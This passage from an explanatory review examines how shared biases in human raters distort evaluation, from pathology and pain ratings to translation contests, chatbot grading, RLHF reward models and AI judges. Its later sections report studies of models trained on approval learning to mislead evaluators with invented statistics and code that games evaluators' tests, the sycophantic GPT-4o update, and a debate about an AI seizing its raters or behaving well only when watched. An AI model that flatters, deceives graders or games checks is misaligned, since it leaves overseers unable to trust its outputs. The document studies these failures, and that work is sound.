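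Either way, a hospital that treats men with a score of 7 or above will treat more of them under the new grading. Later deaths could help show whether the new scores are an improvement. If the new scores rank the men's risk more accurately than the old ones, the later pathologists had learned to see something useful. Scores that only moved everyone up the scale would predict deaths no better than the old ones did.

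*Prostate needle biopsies*, a Danish study of 350 patients, compared re-evaluated biopsies with the original reports and with another standard, the surgically removed prostate. The original and re-evaluated Gleason scores matched exactly for 76.9% of patients, but this doesn't show that either score was correct. Examining the whole prostate can reveal cancer that a small biopsy missed, but not a drift in how pathologists use the scale, because they grade the removed prostate on the same scale.

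### Judging other people's pain

Health professionals tend to underestimate pain when patients' own ratings are the standard. Seers, Derry and colleagues (2018), in *Professionals Underestimate Patients' Pain*, reviewed 80 studies that compared professionals' ratings with patients' ratings. In most of them, the professionals' ratings were lower, and the gap tended to grow as the pain became more severe.

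Unbiased observers could produce part of that second pattern. Anyone who judges pain imperfectly tends to rate the worst cases too low and the mildest too high, because imprecise ratings lie closer to the average. But this doesn't explain why professionals' ratings are lower on average across all patients, which looks like a shared bias.

Experience doesn't seem to bring doctors' pain ratings closer to their patients'. *Pain Rating by Patients and Physicians* (Marquié, Raufaste and colleagues, 2003) found that the gap in an emergency department was larger for experienced doctors than for novices. Perhaps doctors who have seen many terrible injuries compare each new patient with those cases.

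A study can't measure agreement between observers when only one professional rates each patient. The size of the error is also somewhat uncertain, since a doctor and a patient may not mean the same thing by a 7.

### A caution from ultrasound measurements

Researchers sometimes report a panel's "accuracy" without having any outside standard. The elbow study described earlier, *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of medial elbow joint space width*, measured seven surgeons' errors from their own average, so it could not have detected a bias they shared, despite an intraclass correlation of 0.872 between surgeons. Each surgeon was also self-consistent, with an intraclass correlation between 0.86 and 0.97 when they measured the same 130 images again at least two weeks later.

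The surgeon with the most ultrasound experience, ten years, had the third-largest error by this measure, averaging 2.54 millimetres against 2.8 for the whole group. The measurements fit two explanations equally well. Either the group average was correct and this surgeon measured the gap too narrow, or this surgeon was correct and the other six all measured it too wide, giving the panel a shared bias of about a tenth of the gap.

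The researchers acknowledge that they had no gold standard and that the differences could be valid alternative readings of the anatomy. Their study is useful for estimating how much two surgeons' measurements are likely to differ. To test for a shared bias, they could have had the surgeons measure images of a model joint with a known gap.

### Judging trustworthiness from faces

People tend to agree about which strangers look trustworthy. In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness from Faces* (2013), Rule, Krendl and colleagues tested whether these judgments are accurate. Participants' ratings of photographs did not distinguish corporate criminals from other executives, or military criminals from military heroes. The researchers also gave students a chance to cheat on a test, then had other people rate the students' faces. The ratings were unrelated to who had cheated.

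Agreement in this field can seem higher than it is, because researchers often report the reliability of the average of many raters' scores. With 40 raters, this reliability can be 0.93 even if any two raters' scores correlate at only 0.25.

Other researchers argue that these impressions contain some truth. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. If both qualities follow a normal distribution, the more trustworthy-looking of two strangers would be the more trustworthy one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Foo and colleagues think accuracy this modest is unlikely to be of practical use.

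The dispute is partly about the standard. Whether a person cheats on one test is a poor measure of lifelong honesty, and a poor measure makes any correlation look smaller. If the measure of trustworthiness had a reliability of only 0.25, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.14. However, Rule and colleagues found that the type of photograph affected how trustworthy a person looked, so raters may partly be agreeing about the picture rather than the person.

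Even a correlation of 0.28 between ratings and trustworthiness would account for only about 8% of the variation in trustworthiness. Most of what raters agree on would then be an item-specific shared bias, unrelated to whether the person can be trusted.

### Which tasks produced shared errors?

The clearest shared errors came from judgements of pain and faces, where raters could not observe the quality they were rating. A doctor can't feel a patient's pain, and a photograph doesn't show whether someone will cheat. Raters therefore have to rely on the same few visible signs, and signs that mislead one rater will probably mislead the others. The listening test was at the other extreme, because raters could compare each answer with a written list. Biopsies fall in between, because pathologists can see the tissue but have to decide which number to give it, and the whole profession can change how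 it makes that decision.

The standards differed as well as the tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. Doctors' ratings were checked against patients' ratings of their own pain, and ratings of faces against whether the students had cheated, so neither standard came from anyone who had trained the raters. In both education studies that compared raters with experts, the experts had trained the raters, so any mistakes the experts had taught would count as accurate scores. The 92.8% match on the listening test is therefore good evidence that the raters applied the scoring guide as the expert intended, but weaker evidence that the guide was right.

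## How accurate are people who grade AI outputs?

Some of the most thorough comparisons of graders against a stricter standard come from machine translation. Many concern the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has ranked translation systems by human ratings since 2006. Professional translators are expensive, so for years WMT used ratings from researchers and crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks).

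### Crowd workers and professional translators

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) checked WMT's 2020 ratings for English to German and Chinese to English. They chose ten translations of each test set, including two or three by people, and had professional translators mark the errors. A minor error usually carried a penalty of one point, a major error five, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. Three translators marked each passage, and its final score was the average of their three scores.

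WMT's rankings correlated weakly with the professionals' rankings for the German set and negatively for the Chinese set. The professionals placed every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters for the Chinese set had scored only one of the human translations, and it came last of nine.

This doesn't prove that WMT's raters shared a bias. Freitag and colleagues couldn't compare the raters with each other because WMT had about one usable rating for every two passages in the German set and fewer than one per passage in the Chinese set. The raters had also done a different job. On the Chinese set, crowd workers compared each translation with another English version and never saw the Chinese. On the German set, the raters were researchers and translators.

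Another part of the study gives better evidence. Freitag and colleagues asked crowd workers and a second group of professionals to score the same translations from 0 to 6. Here are the average scores for four of the German translations.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
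| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

The crowd workers rated all four translations higher than the professionals did, and the machine translations much higher. Each average covers 1,418 passages, so random error can't explain gaps of this size. If a single rating were typically off by 1.5 points at random, the average would be off by only about 0.04. By the professionals' standard, the crowd workers shared a bias that depended on what they were rating.

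Each passage had only one crowd rating, so we don't know how much the crowd workers agreed with each other. Some may have clicked 5 without reading much. Others probably missed real mistakes. A 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues, cited by Freitag and colleagues, found that crowd workers accept subtle translation errors more readily than professionals do.

The crowd workers ranked the German translations well. Their average ratings put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of translations in the same order as the professionals' error marks. WMT's ratings matched the professionals on only 29 pairs, even though they came from researchers and translators. Noise probably explains much of the difference, because WMT had half as many ratings per passage and had rated different documents for different systems. On the Chinese set, where the machine translations were closer in quality, the crowd workers matched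 the professionals on only 27 of 45 pairs.

The professionals who used the simple scale did best. They ordered 44 of the 45 German pairs the same way as the professionals who marked errors, and every Chinese pair except one tie. The two groups agreed much less on single passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, so most of their individual errors must have averaged out over the test set. The professionals didn't know which translations were human, but if translators in general favour a style that human translators use, both groups would share that preference and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

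### How translation contests grade now

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how WMT graded translations in 16 language pairs. Professional translators, linguists and other experienced annotators graded ten of the pairs, and a selected, paid crowd of bilingual speakers graded the other six. For 14 pairs, raters marked minor and major errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers could measure agreement because each passage was annotated twice and everyone working on a language pair had to grade a common batch.

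The correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai translations to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. These figures probably depend as much on the translations as on the raters. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and the systems' average scores ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, so raters could easily agree on the differences. For English to Chinese, the averages ranged only from 70.5 to 88.4, and the correlation was 0.23.

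The Serbian ratings had a correlation of 0.57. A translation researcher who reviewed them found that raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as wrong. Raters had also penalised several systems for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. They sometimes marked every word as an error, but their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. The researcher thought two of these systems might deserve better scores. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that the raters shared an objection to the alphabet but disagreed about how much it mattered.

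Even experienced raters often mark different words as errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a 2025 WMT test that compared the characters marked by human annotators and AI systems with those marked in a reference annotation. The test used F1, a score that falls when someone misses errors or marks correct text. Human annotators scored 47%, compared with 9–13% for the best AI systems. However, the reference was also made by human annotators, so the 47% measures how well annotators matched each other more than how many real errors they found.

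Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested whether professional translators grade better when they see several translations at once. The translators graded ten English-to-Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a person. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points when they saw one translation at a time and 17 points when they saw three. The time spent on each passage also fell, from 78 seconds to 54.

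But they also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, and gave all ten translations higher average scores. Perhaps comparing translations taught them not to mark harmless differences, or perhaps they overlooked real mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues judged the method by agreement between raters, each rater's self-consistency and the stability of the ranking, none of which can show which explanation is right.

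Their results also conflict with those of WMT's 2025 contest, where other professionals ranked the human translation first for English to Japanese, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb. In the three-at-a-time condition, the human translation came third, behind both systems. The experiment used only part of the contest's material, so both panels may be right about the passages they read. If that doesn't explain the difference, at least one panel was wrong about whether the human translation was the best.

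WMT (2026) plans to use side-by-side grading in this year's contest. People will grade all the entries except obviously broken ones. In 2025, WMT used automatic scores to choose which systems people graded.

### Grading supportive replies and chatbot answers

Crowd workers were also more generous than experts when they graded empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. People wrote all the replies, so the study tests how graders judge empathy in general rather than in AI answers, but developers need the same kind of judgement when they evaluate chatbots that offer support.

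Three communication experts, all among the paper's authors, graded the conversations on 21 scales, such as how far a reply would make someone feel understood. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Between two experts, the median across the scales was 0.58. Between the crowd workers' average and the experts' median rating, it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion section gives 0.20, but the 21 published values have a median of 0.33.)

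The crowd workers' average was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 scales. Random error would lower kappa, but it wouldn't push the averages in the same direction on most scales. Inattention or a habit of choosing high numbers could. Three of the scales measured faults, such as dismissing someone's emotions, so a high score on them is a criticism. In one of the four data sets, crowd workers with up to an hour of training found strong signs of understanding in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%.

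Kumar and colleagues don't report how well the crowd workers agreed with each other in the main study, and in one data set only one crowd worker rated each conversation. An example suggests that they often disagreed. The experts considered the phrase "we all wish things were different" in one reply dismissive. One of four crowd workers agreed, and the others interpreted it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding. The low kappa therefore probably reflects both disagreement among the crowd workers and a shared tendency to rate generously.

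The crowd may have been right in some cases. For some conversations, the people who had asked for help also rated the replies. On six of nine scales, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers both gave high ratings to be polite. But the recipient seems a better judge of whether a reply made them feel understood than an expert on empathy.

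*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors ask a question, receive anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The researchers sampled these votes and asked experts to fact-check the same answers and choose the better one. Visitors agreed with an individual expert almost as often (about 73–83% of the time) as two experts agreed with each other (about 79–90%).

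This agreement is fairly good evidence that the votes are not arbitrary or careless. However, some comparisons were between a strong model and a much weaker one, and raters can agree on those without noticing subtle errors. Raters who match 80% of an expert's choices could also still have a preference, such as a liking for longer answers, that affects the remaining 20%.

### Features that sway graders

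An experiment can test for this kind of preference by changing one feature of an answer, such as its tone, while keeping its quality the same. If graders see the versions at random, chance differences between graders average out, so a consistent difference in average ratings shows that the feature affects graders as a group. This works even if nobody measures agreement, but it doesn't show how many graders are affected.

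In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark different kinds of errors. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors in the assertive answers. To check whether those answers actually contained fewer errors, the researchers annotated a sample themselves. The comparison suggested that the crowd workers missed more of the errors in assertive text. The researchers also found that people gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores.

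An assertive tone probably persuades graders because people often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. This is sometimes reasonable with human speakers, who may hesitate when they don't know the answer. But a language model can state a guess as firmly as a well-known fact, so its tone may be a poor guide to whether it is right.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.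 Developers can therefore reduce the problem by changing how models write, without retraining the graders.

Fluency can hide mistakes too, particularly from graders who can't check the content. For instance, the crowd workers who graded WMT's Chinese set could only check whether a fluent translation had changed the meaning by comparing it with another English version. Graders using this method may also penalise a good translation because it is worded differently.

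Graders can also prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of AI answers and found that, other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's stated views. The researchers also asked people to choose between a truthful correction of a common misconception and a well-written answer that endorsed it. People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

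More recent experiments have studied flattery in conversations about people's own lives and opinions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 participants read or take part in conversations about personal conflicts. Participants rated replies that took their side as higher in quality and trusted the flattering AI more. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that people discussing political topics also preferred chatbots that agreed with them. Participants considered those chatbots unbiased, but rated chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

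Asking people to rate flattery directly may not solve the problem, because they can confuse flattery with other qualities, as raters apparently did in the audit of Gemini models.

Graders who prefer answers that match their own beliefs don't always make the same errors. Suppose two graders with opposite political views score the same answer about gun control. The one whose view it supports will score it higher, and the manager can see from their low agreement that there is a problem. If both graders believe the same medical myth, they will agree on the same mistake.

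On websites where users grade answers to their own questions, a flattering model can get high scores from everyone. For example, it might tell one user that gun laws are too strict and another that they are too lenient, and both would rate it highly. Because the two users never grade the same answer, their scores can't be used to calculate an agreement statistic.

### How a bias can change a ranking

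Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60 correctly. Graders pass every correct answer. Model A usually sounds unsure when it is wrong, so graders pass only 10% of its wrong answers. Model B sounds confident, so they pass 50% of its wrong answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all passed | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong answers passed | 3 | 20 |
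| Score from graders | 73% | 80% |

Model B wins by seven points when it should have lost by ten, yet the graders may have agreed on every answer. Adding more questions wouldn't correct this error. With 1,000 questions, chance would typically change the difference between the scores by about two points, so model B's lead would look secure.

A constant bias, such as five extra points for each model, would cancel and leave model A ten points ahead. Passing the same *share* of each model's wrong answers is slightly different, because model B has more wrong answers. If graders passed half of them for both models, model A would score 85% and model B 80%. This narrows the lead but can't reverse it. If w is the share of wrong answers that graders pass, then

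model A's lead = (70 + 30w) − (60 + 40w) = 10(1 − w)

If graders pass the same share of each model's wrong answers, model A stays ahead unless they pass all of them. The ranking can reverse only if they pass a larger share of model B's wrong answers. If they pass 10% of model A's wrong answers, model B takes the lead once they pass more than 32.5% of its wrong answers. This could easily happen if developers trained only model B on human approval and so made its mistakes more convincing.

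In a similar case, Freitag and colleagues studied German translations that included human paraphrases, which linguists had produced by rewording existing translations as freely as they could. Professionals scored the paraphrases 0.37 points above the best machine translation, while crowd workers scored them 0.07 points below it.

Chance could explain the crowd's narrow preference for the machine translation, but it is a less likely explanation for why the paraphrase lost its 0.37-point lead. WMT's own raters had ranked the paraphrase last of ten and this machine translation third. Freitag and colleagues think that such raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. A free translation loses points for being harder to grade, so the bias doesn't cancel out when the two kinds are compared.

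### Developers who thought AI made them faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI system has helped them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

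The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39%). A task that would take 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took about 80.

Each developer in METR's study estimated the effect on their own work, so METR couldn't measure agreement in the usual sense. But the average estimate was wrong by almost 40 percentage points, and random errors would mostly have cancelled. Outside experts were even less accurate, though their forecasts nearly agreed. Economists predicted an average saving of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%, and both groups were wrong by nearly 60 percentage points.

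The measured slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their projects well. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less time for new participants (from 15% less to 9% more). Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned against online posts that treated the 18% as an established gain, since METR considers the data unreliable.

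The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The tasks with the largest expected time savings were therefore often missing from the data. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long they had spent on any one task.

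METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, and that its new estimates are more likely too low than too high. Some developers report very large gains. METR warns that such reports can be "quite unreliable", as the first trial showed. The second trial can't show how far off they are, because its measurements leave out much of the work where AI might help most.

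## What happens when biased ratings are used to train models and test AI judges?

A panel that overrates a finished AI system misleads people about how good it is. If developers also train the system on the panel's ratings, the bias changes the system's answers.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the AI model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much, developers use these ratings to train a *reward model*, a second program that predicts how people would rate any answer. The AI model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat this process many thousands of times without collecting more ratings from people.

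*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward model is two steps away from what developers want. Developers may want correct answers, but they collect ratings from people who have limited time and overlook some mistakes, and the reward model only approximates those ratings.

### How each kind of error affects training

When people choose between pairs of answers, developers usually fit the reward model with this formula:

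probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, A's reward is about 1.39 higher than B's. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so a bias that raters share does no harm if it shifts both rewards by the same amount.

Independent random errors mostly increase the number of ratings needed for training. Suppose careful graders prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time. If a fifth of the graders click at random, the figure drops to 74%. The correct answer still earns the higher reward, but developers need 1.5 to 2 times as many ratings to be equally sure of this. With too few ratings, the reward model picks up accidental errors that training can exploit, but these shrink as developers collect more ratings.

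Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce a bias that graders share on a particular item. If a wrong answer is so well written that 60% of graders prefer it, extra ratings only make the estimate of that preference more precise. The reward model will correctly predict that people like such answers, and training will produce more of them.

Training also amplifies the bias in the original ratings. In the earlier example, true quality had a variance of 1, and the item-specific bias had a mean of zero and a variance of 0.5. Suppose both are normally distributed and the reward model predicts the panel's average rating perfectly. The AI model writes several answers to each question, and training favours the one with the highest predicted rating.

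| Answers to choose from | Gain in predicted rating | Gain in true quality | Overrating of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

Even biased ratings are useful here, because the chosen answers are better. But an answer can be chosen because it is good or because it is overrated, and usually both are partly true. So a bias that averages zero across all answers raises the ratings of the answers that training favours by an average of one point.

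The result is worse when the AI model can't find a better answer. Model B in the earlier ranking example got 60 of 100 questions right but scored 80%, because it sounded confident when it was wrong. Suppose that half of its wrong answers had sounded hesitant before training, and that graders had passed only 10% of those. Its score would then have been 72%, and training it to sound confident would have added eight points without making any more answers correct.

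### Yudkowsky's argument and the replies to it

In 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *AGI Ruin*, a list by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Point 20 is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of people's ratings includes those errors, so a system that learns the ratings perfectly will expect high scores in the cases that fool people. Yudkowsky draws the extreme conclusion that if a powerful AI then maximises those scores perfectly, the people who gave the ratings die. He argues elsewhere in the list that an AI could also get a high score by deceiving or replacing the raters.

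Few people dispute the first half of this, which is the statistical argument above. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects comments from eight researchers at Google's AI laboratory. One mostly agreed with point 20 but called it misleading, because researchers hope to build an oversight process smarter than the model, so the model can't easily exploit its errors. Another agreed with the literal statement but was unsure whether people could correct enough of the errors in the feedback that matters most.

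*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about the same point, examines why a slightly wrong reward would be fatal and not just harmful. One participant first argues that training discourages the misleading answers that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so accidental misrepresentation may slowly become skilled deception. He wonders whether people could avoid this by rating a fixed set of descriptions that the AI didn't write, but then realises that the AI would learn to exploit the reward model trained on those ratings instead.

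The other participant replies that a small error everywhere would be harmless, but that people's ratings are sometimes far from what they want. He gives the example of his visits to a theme park, where queues took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of his memories. An AI that planned outings to earn high ratings afterwards would have little reason to shorten the queues.

The two also discuss what an AI would learn from such ratings. It might form a reasonable idea of human happiness and also learn to predict what raters will say. Whenever that idea and the prediction differ during training, the AI gets more reward by following the prediction. The first participant objects that training would punish anything as drastic as seizing the raters, and that an AI would probably learn simple rules against hurting people long before it understood how the ratings worked. The second answers that a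 capable AI might recognise a simulated test and avoid seizing the simulated raters only because real raters were watching.

He also points out that Yudkowsky's claim only describes what happens if an AI ends up maximising human ratings. Whether training produces such an AI is a separate question. Yudkowsky himself argues in point 16 that training an AI on a goal doesn't reliably make it pursue that goal. Developers also usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point during RLHF, so current training is far from perfect maximisation. Point 20 is a good reason to expect that shared errors will get into the reward, but concluding that this leads to extinction requires several further assumptions.

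### Systematic errors in debates between AI systems

Debate is one attempt at the smarter oversight the DeepMind researcher hoped for. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a hard question and break it into smaller ones, until a person can judge one directly. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who helped invent debate, considers what happens when that person is systematically wrong.

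The procedure can overcome random mistakes by asking for enough answers. A systematic mistake produces the same wrong answer each time, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the person's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of the questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when her argument would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

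A reader objected that Bob may then be able to defeat almost any argument. If there are a million possible questions and ε is 1%, Bob can replace 10,000 answers. An argument about one computer program might depend on only 50 answers, and he could replace them all. The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time can check some questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the AI stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method sets ε by how high it can go before useful progress stops, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

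Even an accurate measurement of ε might not help, because people may be right about ordinary questions and wrong about the ones that come up in a debate. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. If trained debaters find it easier to win with confusing questions, most of their questions may come from the other 1%. This seriously weakens the reply that systematic errors are rare. Irving has called systematic human bias "a big issue" for debate, since it can make even the ideal version of the procedure unsafe, whether or not training can produce that version.

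*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, if an agent makes 100 obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, five obvious and eight subtle errors remain. The work now has far fewer errors, but most of those left are subtle, and another review by similar people would miss most of the subtle ones again.

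### An experiment on approval and correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a different model wrote a program to solve a given problem.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the first model. One used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the second task, they had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they simulated one. People in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the simulated reward model rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its rewards correlated with human verdicts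 at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

People then judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Participants earned more for correct verdicts.

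| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simulated reward | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of the reading answers, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

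The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of wrong answers doesn't affect it. It also suggests that training can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. If all wrong reading answers were equally convincing, two evaluators would have agreed on about 50% of them before training with the general reward and 58% afterwards.

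Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Evaluators spent at least as long on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests for the later programs. Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. More importantly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models' answers became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem.

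The outputs changed in ways that fit this explanation. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards it argued more consistently, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Programs written after training were harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually look for. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier version had passed 58.3%, even though it usually failed an evaluator's first test.

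Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar method to identify programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but here it did little better than chance. The experiment doesn't show that the models meant to mislead people, although the paper's title suggests they did. Rewarding approval would make convincing mistakes more common even if a model had no such aim.

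An important limit of the experiment is how little time evaluators had. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (units of text), which most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read, but evaluators had only three minutes. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and people who could read the whole passage would surely catch more mistakes. However, Wen and colleagues point out that many ratings of AI answers come from people who spend even less time.

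The two models each had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Becoming persuasive may be easier for a weak model than becoming correct, while a stronger model might earn more reward by solving the problem. But a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Evaluators gave only an overall verdict on correctness, and more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. The results are good evidence that biased ratings can cause this problem, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in current systems.

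### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A related problem arose in public use when an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

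OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that the checks produced something like hundreds of signals. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their concern. It released the update because of the positive user reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

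Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and user trial over its testers. The user trial was an especially weak check because it had the same bias as the new reward signal. If people like being flattered, they will rate a flattering model highly both during training and during the trial. The testers were useful because they were judging something other than user approval.

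This episode doesn't mean that a vague feeling should always stop a release. A company with many testers will often find someone who thinks a new model seems odd, and we can't tell from one case how often such people are right. We also can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the explanation is OpenAI's own and the update combined several changes. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made the flattery worse in some cases.

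### AI judges that copy the panel

Developers also use human ratings to choose AI judges, which can grade answers faster and more cheaply than people. Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with a human panel, so a judge can score well by repeating the panel's mistakes, as in the example of the ten answers.

Suppose a panel's pass-or-fail verdicts are right on 80 of 100 answers. One AI judge is right 95% of the time, both on the answers the panel got right and on those it got wrong. It agrees with the panel on 76 of the first group and one of the second, or 77 in total. A second judge repeats the panel's verdict 95% of the time, so it agrees with the panel on 95 answers but is right on only 77. A developer who chooses the judge that agrees with the panel more often will pick the second, even though it is less accurate.

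Even a perfect judge would agree with this panel only 80% of the time. A judge can score higher only by repeating some of the panel's mistakes. Developers don't usually know the panel's accuracy, so they can't tell at what point higher agreement stops being a sign of a better judge. If they then use the judge's scores to train a model, they will reward the same mistakes on far more answers than any human panel could read.

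### Errors that AI judges share

Comparing several AI judges with each other may not reveal their mistakes either. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, combined four language models with five prompts to make 20 AI annotators. They compared the AI annotators' labels for replies to YouTube videos with human coders' labels from an earlier study. The main results cover 2,459 replies, each labelled as rational or not.

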